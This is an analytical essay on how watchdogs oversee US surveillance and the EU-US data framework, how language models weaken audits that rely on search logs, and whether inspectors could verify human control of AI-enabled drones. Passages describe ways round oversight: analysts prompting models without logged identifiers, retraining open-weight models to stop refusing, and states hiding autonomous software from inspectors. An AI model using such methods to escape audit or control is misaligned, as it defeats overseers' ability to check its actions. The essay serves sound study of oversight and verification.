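The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counter-terrorism programmes. The Record describes it as a bipartisan panel of five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for six-year terms. Members have access to classified material, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits that access for the board's major role in exposing violations of Section 702. The board can publish findings and advice but cannot order an agency to do anything. According to PCLOB, Executive Order 14086 encourages it to review the complaints system for foreigners each year and certify publicly whether the system follows the order.

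Inspectors general are auditors inside US agencies. They have a right to their agency's records and can examine almost anything it does, including buying data and developing weapons. They can recommend changes but not order them, and the defence secretary can stop a Pentagon inquiry on national security grounds if he tells Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving the required notice, but did not reinstate them.

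The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of federal judges with life tenure. Each year it reviews the rules for collecting, searching and sharing Section 702 data, though not the individual targets, and it can make the government fix the rules or stop. The court used to hear mostly from the government, but independent advisers must now take part in every annual review (PCLOB, 2026). Such advisers can have an effect. One warned that using the data to vet travellers might expose Americans' identities, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) calls the strict limits that followed possible "overkill".

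Europeans can bring a complaint to the Data Protection Review Court only through their national privacy regulator, which first forwards it to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The court, a Justice Department body whose judges come from outside the government, can review that officer's decision and order an agency to delete data. Whatever the outcome, the complainant is then told that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy. Neither the complainant nor their government learns whether the agency broke the rules.

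| Body | What it examines | What it can order | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | Counter-terrorism programmes; the foreigners' complaints system | Nothing | The president, unless the courts decide otherwise |
| Inspectors general | Almost anything their agency does | Nothing | The president, after notice to Congress |
| Surveillance court | Annual Section 702 rules; warrants for targets in the United States | Changes to the rules, or an end to collection | Congress, by impeachment |
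| Review court | Foreigners' complaints about signals intelligence | Remedies that bind the agencies | The attorney general, for cause; the president too, according to critics |

Scott (2026) reports in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that the review court had received only two complaints by late May 2026. That is too few to reveal much about American conduct. If one in a hundred of the 268,590 foreigners targeted under Section 702 in 2023 had been targeted wrongly, there would be a 98% chance that neither complainant was one of them, even if both had been picked at random from the targets. Since people rarely know that an agency is watching them, many of those who complain have probably never been targets.

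### A board with one member

The January 2025 removals left the board with one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record notes that the chair was already due to leave, so the removals of two other Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, were decisive. With fewer than three members, the board cannot open or close projects, but its staff can continue work the board had already approved.

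LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ordered their return. The statute does not say that the president needs a reason to remove a member, but the judge inferred from the board's structure and function that Congress meant to require one. That July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, put the order on hold. The two men argued that a hold would deprive the board of a quorum, but the court noted that the Supreme Court had kept dismissed officials out of other agencies despite a similar argument. The appeal reached a panel of judges in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer took Congress's decision to move the board out of the president's own office as a sign that it wanted the board to be independent.

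The staff have kept publishing. In September 2025 PCLOB (2025) reported that, "based on the information available", no intelligence agency had yet had a significant incident of non-compliance with Executive Order 14086. In April 2026 the staff published a largely favourable report on Section 702, two and a half weeks before the law was due to expire. They found that the FBI had followed its latest rules on searching for Americans' messages 98.5% of the time and had made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from more than 57,000 in 2023. They also worried that agents had become too reluctant to search.

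Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the result "a BethCLOB report". A board spokesperson told Nextgov that the staff were following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024. The critics have a point that dissent is missing, since earlier boards had members of both parties who could publish their disagreements. But the staff have kept some independence from the agencies. A later report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity".

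The compliance figures would be of limited use to a foreign government even if the board had all five members. The board's staff put compliance with the targeting rules above 99%, but those rules mainly require that the target be a foreigner abroad who probably has useful intelligence. If the NSA targets a German engineer who fits that description, it has generally complied. The 99% figure doesn't measure whether reading her messages was proportionate, which is a separate question under Executive Order 14086.

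The surveillance court may have judged the programme more harshly than the staff did. It renewed its approval of the programme on 17 March 2026, but a US senator has said that it "found major compliance problems". The government had 180 days to declassify and publish the ruling, and missed the deadline of 13 September. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the ruling in October and sued ODNI on 24 November (Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The problems may concern something the staff did not examine, and senators who oppose a programme have reason to describe its failings strongly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the court was harsher than the staff, because the government has published the favourable account but not the ruling.

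### The dispute over independence

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935. This time the Court reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must control who runs it (Mondaq, 2026).

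The Commission's 2023 decision approving data transfers described the FTC as an independent authority whose members had that protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), a statement from Max Schrems's campaign group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision and calls for the decision to be withdrawn. On 31 July the EDPB wrote to ask Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, to examine closely whether the ruling affected the framework's validity (Hunton (2026)).

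Officials on both sides defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Commerce Department, saw no practical effect because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the judgment was "chiefly related to the commercial side" and not to government access. She described the matter as under "ongoing assessment" (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). It is unclear how the Commission answered the EDPB.

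Klingvall is right that the FTC polices companies and has no authority over the NSA. But the safeguards against the NSA were weaker than the FTC's to begin with, because no statute protects the review court's judges from removal. Executive Order 14086 bars the attorney general from removing them except for reasons such as misconduct, but a president can change or revoke the order at any time.

A US president may be able to depart from an executive order without announcing it. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed part of a secret Justice Department opinion. Under that opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has modified or waived it, and does not need to issue a new one. If that is still the government's view, a foreign state could not tell from reading Executive Order 14086 in the Federal Register whether the United States was still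 following it in full.

The argument for relying on the order is that it has survived. It was still in force on 20 July 2026, when, according to PCLOB, Williams met McGrath to discuss the board's role under it. By then Trump had scrapped Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and his policy on arms assurances. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the data framework, and openly revoking the order would put their transfers at risk. A secret waiver would do so only if someone revealed it. Schrems also overstates the case when he says the United States has no independent authorities left, because *Slaughter* does not affect judges with life tenure, including those on the surveillance court.

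The French politician Philippe Latombe asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It noted that only the attorney general could dismiss the review court's judges, and only for cause, and that neither he nor the intelligence agencies could interfere in their work. It also held that EU law did not require an independent body to approve bulk collection in advance if a court could review it afterwards.

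Those findings describe the American rules as they stood on 10 July 2023, because a court hearing a request for annulment judges a decision by the facts at the time of its adoption. The removals from the oversight board came 18 months later, so they did not count. The judges noted that the Commission has to keep monitoring American law, so the body that negotiated the safeguards is left to judge whether they still work.

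Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice and was still awaiting a ruling in mid-November 2026. Mondaq expects one in early to mid-2027 and thinks there is at least a reasonable possibility that the Court will strike down the decision. An appeal covers only points of law, so the Court could also uphold the decision without considering what has happened since. But if a challenge starts in a national court, the judges reviewing the decision must take later events into account, as the Court of Justice held in the first *Schrems* case in 2015. Schrems said in August that he was preparing a new challenge, but Mondaq estimates that a case begun in 2026 would not reach the Court until 2029 or 2030.

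### Could these bodies audit AI?

Oversight of intercepted messages depends heavily on search logs. An analyst who wants an American's messages types a name, phone number or email address, and the system records it so that an auditor can later ask for the reason. A language model does not need such an identifier. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, gives the example of an analyst who asks a model who is organising a protest. The model can return a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone having typed that person's name. It can also write its own search terms and run them through an agent. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review article on Section 702, explains that modern search engines can use a model behind an ordinary search box, so an analyst may not know that one is involved.

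Searches can go uncounted even without AI. One FBI system had a drop-down menu that let agents narrow their results to particular people in a conversation, some of whom might be Americans. The FBI did not treat this as a separate search until the Justice Department decided that it was one, and agents' use of the menu now counts as several searches. Auditors who checked only the recorded searches would have missed it. The government would also have to decide how to count a question put to a language model.

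Models also weaken the limits on how long agencies keep messages. Agencies must normally delete messages after five years unless someone has marked them as potentially useful. Patel suspects that analysts will mark more messages if they think a model might later find connections that a person would miss. That would also loosen the limits for Europeans in practice, because Executive Order 14086 lets agencies keep foreigners' information only where they could keep comparable information about Americans.

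An auditor may struggle to reconstruct an analyst's search. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so running the search again may not show what the analyst saw. The agency would have to save the question, the model version, the messages retrieved and the answer. Companies may refuse to share their training data even with the government, so an inspector general who found a pattern of errors might be unable to trace the cause.

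Under their present powers, an inspector general could ask for saved questions and answers, and the surveillance court could make saving them a condition of its annual approval. If the court has already examined these AI tools, its analysis is classified. The oversight board could not start an audit of these records without a quorum, unless it had approved one before January 2025.

Congress could also require it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Congress in January that Section 702 is one of the few surveillance powers with an expiry date, which makes each renewal a rare chance to change the rules (Goitein (2026)). Congress then let the section lapse on 12 June, but collection continues under the surveillance court's existing approval until March 2027, according to ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). Patel wants agencies to disclose how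 their models perform and show that the rules on searching and deletion still work when analysts use the models. Her proposals are about Americans, though Europeans would benefit from the ones on deletion.

Data that agencies buy is much harder for the watchdogs to oversee. The surveillance court has no authority over purchases, and the review court considers only complaints about signals intelligence. A 2024 policy on commercial data lets each agency decide which datasets are sensitive, and according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), its tests depend on how much the data reveals about Americans. The purchases also affect many non-Americans. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, and several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of global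 internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

Language models make such data more revealing. In recent studies they have matched anonymous accounts to named LinkedIn profiles, so removing names now offers less protection. The Pentagon appears to want this capability. *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, by the American campaign group Restore the Fourth, quotes press reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow its Claude models to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans. Anthropic refused, but was willing to let the NSA use them on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that contains Section 702. Much of that material is foreigners' messages.

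Inspectors general are the only American watchdogs in the table with a clear way to examine purchases. POGO's *Federal Acquisition of Commercially Available Information* reports that the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security found systemic failures to follow internal policies on buying technology. That finding measured the department against its own rules, so this kind of audit will reveal little about the treatment of foreigners where an agency's rules barely cover them.

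### Britain's commissioner

Britain gives one office most of the powers that the United States divides among several. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must be a current or former senior judge. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years and, apart from narrow cases such as bankruptcy, needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament to dismiss them. When a minister signs an interception warrant, it normally takes effect only after the commissioner or another judge in the office approves it. This applies to bulk interception too, for which Latombe complained that the United States requires no such approval. The office's inspectors also visit the intelligence agencies and read their records.

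British law also covers bought data. An intelligence agency that holds a large dataset mostly about people of no intelligence interest needs a warrant to keep and examine it, whether it bought, intercepted or was given the data. Parliament loosened this requirement in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies said the old rules slowed the training of AI models on them. A judge must normally still approve use of the lighter rules. The office can therefore ask about a purchased dataset that the American review court could not consider.

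Foreigners have some access to this system. People who think a British agency has spied on them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a separate court. The tribunal once refused to consider a privacy claim from two people living abroad, but in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's duty to respect privacy covered them, because the interception took place in Britain.

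The office still depends on what the agencies tell it. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that one of its computer systems did not properly control who could see intercepted material or when staff deleted it. The tribunal ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had been holding data unlawfully since late 2014, and that the Home Office had not made adequate enquiries from December 2016. For part of that time judges had been approving MI5's warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked.

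## What can be learned without the other state's consent?

The British commissioner learned of MI5's failings because MI5 reported them. A foreign government cannot count on the other state to report its own failings, but it has sources that the other state does not control. It can spy, read leaks and press reports, search purchasing records and take apart weapons recovered from a battlefield. It can also ask the companies that sell AI or cloud computing what they know.

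| Source | What it can show about AI use | What it misses | How soon it arrives | How the accused state can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Orders, manuals, test results | Changes that leave no message to intercept | Days to years; often never public | Demand proof the accuser will not release |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | Internal rules and daily practice | Projects with few, carefully vetted staff | Often years | Call the documents forged, outdated or misread |
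| Journalism | Insiders' accounts, checked against one another | Countries where insiders dare not talk | Months to years | Dismiss anonymous sources |
| Purchasing and budget records | What a force is buying, and from whom | Secret contracts; use after delivery | Often before the equipment enters service | Call it research |
| Recovered weapons | Processors, sensors, software on board | What the operator did | Days to a year or more | Call the parts planted, or say a person was in control |
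| Suppliers' records | Dates, volumes and services used | Content, and work on other networks | Weeks, once someone knows what to look for | Call the use lawful and move it elsewhere |

### Spies, contracts and wreckage

A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. To learn how another state uses AI, a government mostly needs human sources, intercepted messages or access to that state's networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes national intelligence among six ways to check compliance with AI rules, and notes that it may work without the other state's cooperation. Part of its argument is that large AI projects involve too many people to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini.

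That argument applies better to the training of very large models, which is their subject, than to military use. An army might adapt an existing model for targeting with a dozen engineers, and could drop a human approval step by changing a setting. Baker and colleagues accept that a violator could limit the work to a few trusted people, and that automation may leave fewer staff who could talk. A large staff does not guarantee exposure either. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people and operated for about fifteen years before an institute director defected.

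Purchasing records often give the earliest warning, because armed forces order equipment before they use it. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. The contracts showed in detail what the Chinese military wanted, but they covered only purchases it was willing to publish. A contract for target-recognition software also does not show whether an officer must confirm the target. A government can stop publishing the records if they become embarrassing.

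Wreckage is harder to withhold. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters a year earlier. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone had chosen a target in that mode, and the manufacturer replied that an operator must press a button before the drone attacks.

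The investigators who examined July's strike in Zaporizhzhia learned more because they had the drone's computer and software. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, so a sceptical government would want neutral experts to examine the parts. This kind of evidence also exists only when one side in a war recovers the other's weapon, and surveillance software leaves no wreckage to recover.

### What Snowden's documents contradicted

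Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied many of the agency's files and gave them to journalists. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, acknowledged the order the next day, confirming that it was genuine.

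USA Today had reported in May 2006, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans. Two of the companies it named denied supplying them in bulk, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had. The government did not confirm the report. This kind of allegation became undeniable only in 2013, when a document supported it.

The order contradicted Clapper's testimony. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden had asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". He later called this answer clearly erroneous. Wyden sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, which oversees the NSA, and already knew the answer, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting Clapper in public.

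When Amnesty International and others challenged Section 702, government lawyers told the Supreme Court that prosecutors would notify defendants if they used evidence from this surveillance, so someone would be able to challenge the law. In February 2013 the Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their communications. It emerged that year that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants, and they began to do so in October. In a separate case, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, used the Verizon order to show that the NSA had its records, and won the 2015 ruling against the bulk collection of phone records.

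Germany's experience comes closest to that of a state checking another's promise. In August 2013 Ronald Pofalla, Chancellor Angela Merkel's chief of staff, said the NSA had assured Germany in writing that it respected German law in Germany. In October Merkel confronted President Obama over evidence that the NSA had targeted her phone. The White House replied that the United States "is not monitoring and will not monitor" her communications, but did not say whether it had done so in the past. The evidence was enough for Merkel to complain to Obama, but Germany's federal prosecutor dropped his year-long investigation in June 2015 because he could not prove the allegation in court.

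Even a genuine document can mislead. One leaked chart seemed to show that the NSA held 1.8 million Dutch phone records from a single month. Ronald Plasterk, the Dutch interior minister, said on television that the Americans had collected them, but in February 2014 he had to admit that Dutch agencies had gathered them and passed them to the NSA.

The legal changes came more slowly than the revelations. In December 2013 a review group ordered by Obama made more than 40 recommendations, and in January 2014 he issued a directive that gave foreigners' data some protection. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed in June 2015, ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records that November, required the government to publish significant opinions of the surveillance court as far as secrecy allowed, and created a panel of independent advisers to the court. Congress left Section 702,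 which matters most to foreigners, largely unchanged.

Foreign courts and parliaments went further in some respects. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the data arrangement that preceded the Privacy Shield, in a case Max Schrems had brought based on Snowden's leaks. A German parliamentary inquiry learned that Germany's foreign intelligence service had searched traffic for the NSA using terms aimed at European targets. Germany rewrote the law governing that service in 2016, and in 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications covers foreigners abroad.

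### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents. The unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people, and three intelligence sources said the unit had used the collection to plan air strikes in Gaza.

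The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The same space would hold about five million hours of drone video at 5 megabits a second, so the reporters could not tell from volume alone what the files contained and needed people who knew.

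Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from a think tank on business and human rights, explains that the review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". The August report was specific enough to prompt a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

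In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September what that review had found so far (Smith, 2025). He said the reviewers examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access".

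CBS News noted that Microsoft had not explained what the evidence showed. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* later confirmed that Covington and its technical consultants had not opened the content either. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, but has not said how the ministry responded. Microsoft therefore acted without independently confirming what the recordings were. It could establish from its own records that the ministry was using the storage and AI services, but the account of their purpose came from the reporters' sources. The rule at issue was also Microsoft's own ban on mass surveillance, not a promise Israel had made to another government.

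Israel's military initially replied that legally supervised agreements governed its work with civilian companies. After publication, it told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping it to store or process data and never had. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's records showed that the ministry had used its storage. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* quotes an unnamed security official as saying that the cut-off had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. According to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access*, the military said that it had expected the move and that Unit 8200 had backed up its data, which comes close to conceding that Microsoft had held the data.

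Unit 8200 also appears to have moved the evidence, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, according to the newspaper's follow-up, published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, and neither the military nor Amazon commented. Microsoft would not tell reporters how it would stop the military, which has hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, from shifting the work to them.

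In 2022 Israel's justice and finance ministries warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data. While the recordings were in the Netherlands, Dutch authorities might have been able to seek them under Dutch law without asking Israel. They probably lost that chance within days of publication. Amazon and Google built data centres inside Israel under a government contract intended to keep official data out of reach of foreign regulators, and by May 2026 defence units had moved much of their cloud work to the two companies, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

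### Why a supplier may see nothing

Microsoft could check the ministry's storage because the ministry was a cloud customer. A cloud company has to know which account used which service, when and how much, at least for billing. Those records can reveal a sudden rise in machine translation or in the use of AI chips, but not whether an analyst was translating the messages of ten suspects or of a whole town.

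An engineer with a security clearance may understand a customer's project but be unable to describe it to a manager abroad without breaking the law. Microsoft is reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the company had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was sufficiently open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems, and the subsidiary's head left in 2026.

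A supplier sees much less when the customer runs the software itself. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it has no visibility into software on customers' own servers or into the Israeli government's cloud work with other providers, so its finding of no breach covered neither. The same is true of an AI model on a classified network. The supplier delivers the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the customer runs them on computers cut off from the public internet. The questions and answers stay there, and anyone cleared to maintain the system must keep them secret. Training can make a model refuse certain requests wherever it runs, which was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the supplier would not learn of a refusal unless someone told it.

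A supplier that publishes its model's weights may not know that it has a military user, because anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The supplier has no user account to suspend or bills to examine. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, although Meta's terms banned military use. Reuters found this in the researchers' own academic papers. If they had published nothing, Meta probably could not have discovered the project from its own records.

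Acting on suppliers' evidence may also make that evidence scarcer. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may avoid private companies, particularly foreign ones. If an agency moves to an open-weight model on its own servers, an outside supplier will no longer have billing records of its use.

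### Using the evidence

Outside evidence is most useful for showing that something is wrong and where to look next. Baker explains that nuclear inspectors look for secret facilities partly through tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigate the suspect sites. In the Microsoft case, the reporters' precise allegations similarly showed Covington's reviewers where to look.

The absence of leaks is much weaker evidence. The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk under court orders in May 2006, and it took seven years for a document to expose the programme. If a secret programme had a one-in-seven chance of being exposed each year, a year without revelations would lower a 20% suspicion of cheating only to about 18%. The true chance is probably smaller, because this estimate comes from a programme that was exposed. Insiders in the United States and Israel have talked to reporters,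 but their counterparts in China or Russia would risk far more. An absence of leaks from Beijing is therefore weaker evidence than an absence of leaks from Washington, and comparing states by their number of scandals would penalise the more open ones.

A government that has proof may not want to show it, because doing so can reveal how it was obtained. In April 1986 President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin about the bombing of a West Berlin nightclub. From his account, the Libyans could tell that someone was reading their cables. But if a government keeps its source secret, other governments cannot use that source to test its claim. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He relied heavily on an Iraqi defector known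 as Curveball, who later admitted that he had made up the story.

Sometimes a government can wait until it can use its evidence without losing much. American, British and French intelligence had watched Iran build a secret uranium enrichment plant near Qom. In September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the site, apparently because it realised that others knew, and days later the three governments made their findings public. Inspectors visited the plant the following month. A government with similar evidence about AI could publish it or complain in private, but no international inspectorate has the right to follow it up.

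## Could inspectors tell whether a human controls a weapon?

A right to inspect would be useful only if inspectors could tell a permitted weapon from a banned one. Inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty could do so even when the two looked the same from outside.

### Counting warheads through a canister wall

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads, but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to move SS-25s into some former SS-20 bases. Crews kept the SS-25 in a sealed canister on its launcher, and American negotiators worried that the canister might hold an SS-20 instead. Warheads give off neutrons, which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

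The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team took measurements at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. On later visits, inspectors measured the outside of each canister while their hosts watched. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the readings. If all the warheads were alike, an SS-20 would have given off about three times as many neutrons as an SS-25, so even a 50% tolerance was enough to tell the two apart.

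Inspectors learned from the check how many warheads a missile carried, but not how to build or defeat the missile. The check was also hard to evade because inspectors reached a site within nine hours, too little time to easily hide a base full of missiles weighing more than 30 tonnes each. Most other INF checks were even simpler and relied on length, diameter and weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*.

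Visual inspection was no longer enough once the two sides disagreed about what a missile could do. In the last years of the INF Treaty, the United States accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. Russia denied that it could. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés in Moscow, but the Americans did not attend because a static display would not show how far the missile could fly.

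### Why autonomy leaves no such trace

A promise to keep a human in control of attacks is also about what a weapon does. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron check, that trained experts can confirm against an objective standard. No equivalent measurement exists for AI, and attempts to work out a model's behaviour from its internal structure do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

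The same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and the difference may be a few lines of code. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for a group of researchers who favour limits on military robots, warned that switching to full autonomy could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) called it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack by itself. Armed forces would consider inspection of their software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

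Lamberth and Scharre likewise point out that updating software is much faster than building another missile. Nine hours' notice of an inspection left a missile base little time to hide anything, but a drone unit could restore its approved software in minutes, before inspectors arrived, and reverse the change the next day.

Gubrud and Altmann did expect that militarily useful autonomous weapons would need long development and large tests, which a cheating state would find hard to conceal. This is still a fair point about swarms meant to destroy tanks or warships. It is weaker for small drones, because an army can use video from ordinary combat flights to train software to recognise vehicles, and the computer that runs the software can fit inside the drone, as it did in the Zaporizhzhia strike.

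### Opening up the weapon

Inspectors might not have to read all of a weapon's software. A drone is made up of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapons release, which pass instructions to one another. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that states open only the relevant subsystems to inspectors. To check a promise that a human decides on each use of force, inspectors would examine weapons release and trace where its instructions come from, assuming that every closed subsystem contains AI. The drone would fail the inspection if an order to fire could come from a closed subsystem. It would pass if such an order could come only through a short, readable piece of code that accepts it from a human operator. This code, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, could let navigation software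 send target coordinates but block it from ordering the weapon to fire.

This would show that the order came from a control station. But the station's software could issue the order without waiting for the operator, so inspectors would have to examine that too. Existing drones are not built in such separate parts, and Mittelsteadt expects states to need years to redesign them. Mittelsteadt also accepts that opening part of a weapon may make it easier to hack.

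A quicker check is to open the casing and look for specialised AI chips. If the weapons-release subsystem has none and is not connected to any other subsystem, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone.

Finding an AI chip in a drone proves little about whether a human controls it, because a remotely piloted drone may use one to navigate without satellite signals or to keep its camera on a target the operator has chosen. Suppose that 90% of autonomous drones and 60% of remotely piloted ones carry AI chips. If inspectors initially thought a drone had a 20% chance of being autonomous, finding a chip would raise that only to about 27%, while finding none would lower it to about 6%.

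Sensors are even less informative, since a human operator needs a camera as much as software does. Inspectors learn more from the absence of a data link than from its presence. Autonomous weapons can operate without a constant link, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains, so they can work where the signal is lost. If a drone that searches for its own targets has no receiver, nobody can be approving those targets in flight. A receiver doesn't show that someone is approving them, because the link may be idle.

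These findings apply only to the weapon as it was on the day of the visit. To detect later changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from any amount of data. Mittelsteadt put the Book of Genesis, 39,808 words, through a common hash function and got 64 characters. Changing one letter would give a completely different result, and nobody can work out the text from the hash. Inspectors could therefore keep the hash without learning any secrets and compute it again on their next visit. If the two hashes matched, the code would be the same.

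A changed hash shows that the software has changed, but not how. Armies at war revise drone software constantly to counter jamming, so most changes would be innocent. A host could also keep the approved code on the drone for inspectors to hash while the drone ran different code.

Mittelsteadt's other idea is a sensor attached to the drone that learns the pattern of radiation its computer normally gives off and reports anything unfamiliar. Pentagon-funded researchers detected inserted malware this way more than 99% of the time. But if each sensor raised one false alarm per thousand hours of flight, a fleet with a thousand drones in the air would produce one every hour. Lamberth and Scharre also warn that if a state improved its software just before a conflict, even an accurate alert could convince its rivals that it was cheating.

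### Watching exercises

Foreign observers already attend large military exercises in Europe under the Vienna Document, an agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Altmann proposes that states accept similar visits for uncrewed weapons, and lists two signs of hidden autonomy: a reaction too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could direct.

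Observers could estimate how much control humans had from the number of operators and the pace of strikes. Suppose 200 drones strike 200 separate targets within a minute and the observers count 20 operators. Each operator had ten targets, and six seconds to find, judge and approve each one. Either software chose the targets or the operators approved them with almost no review.

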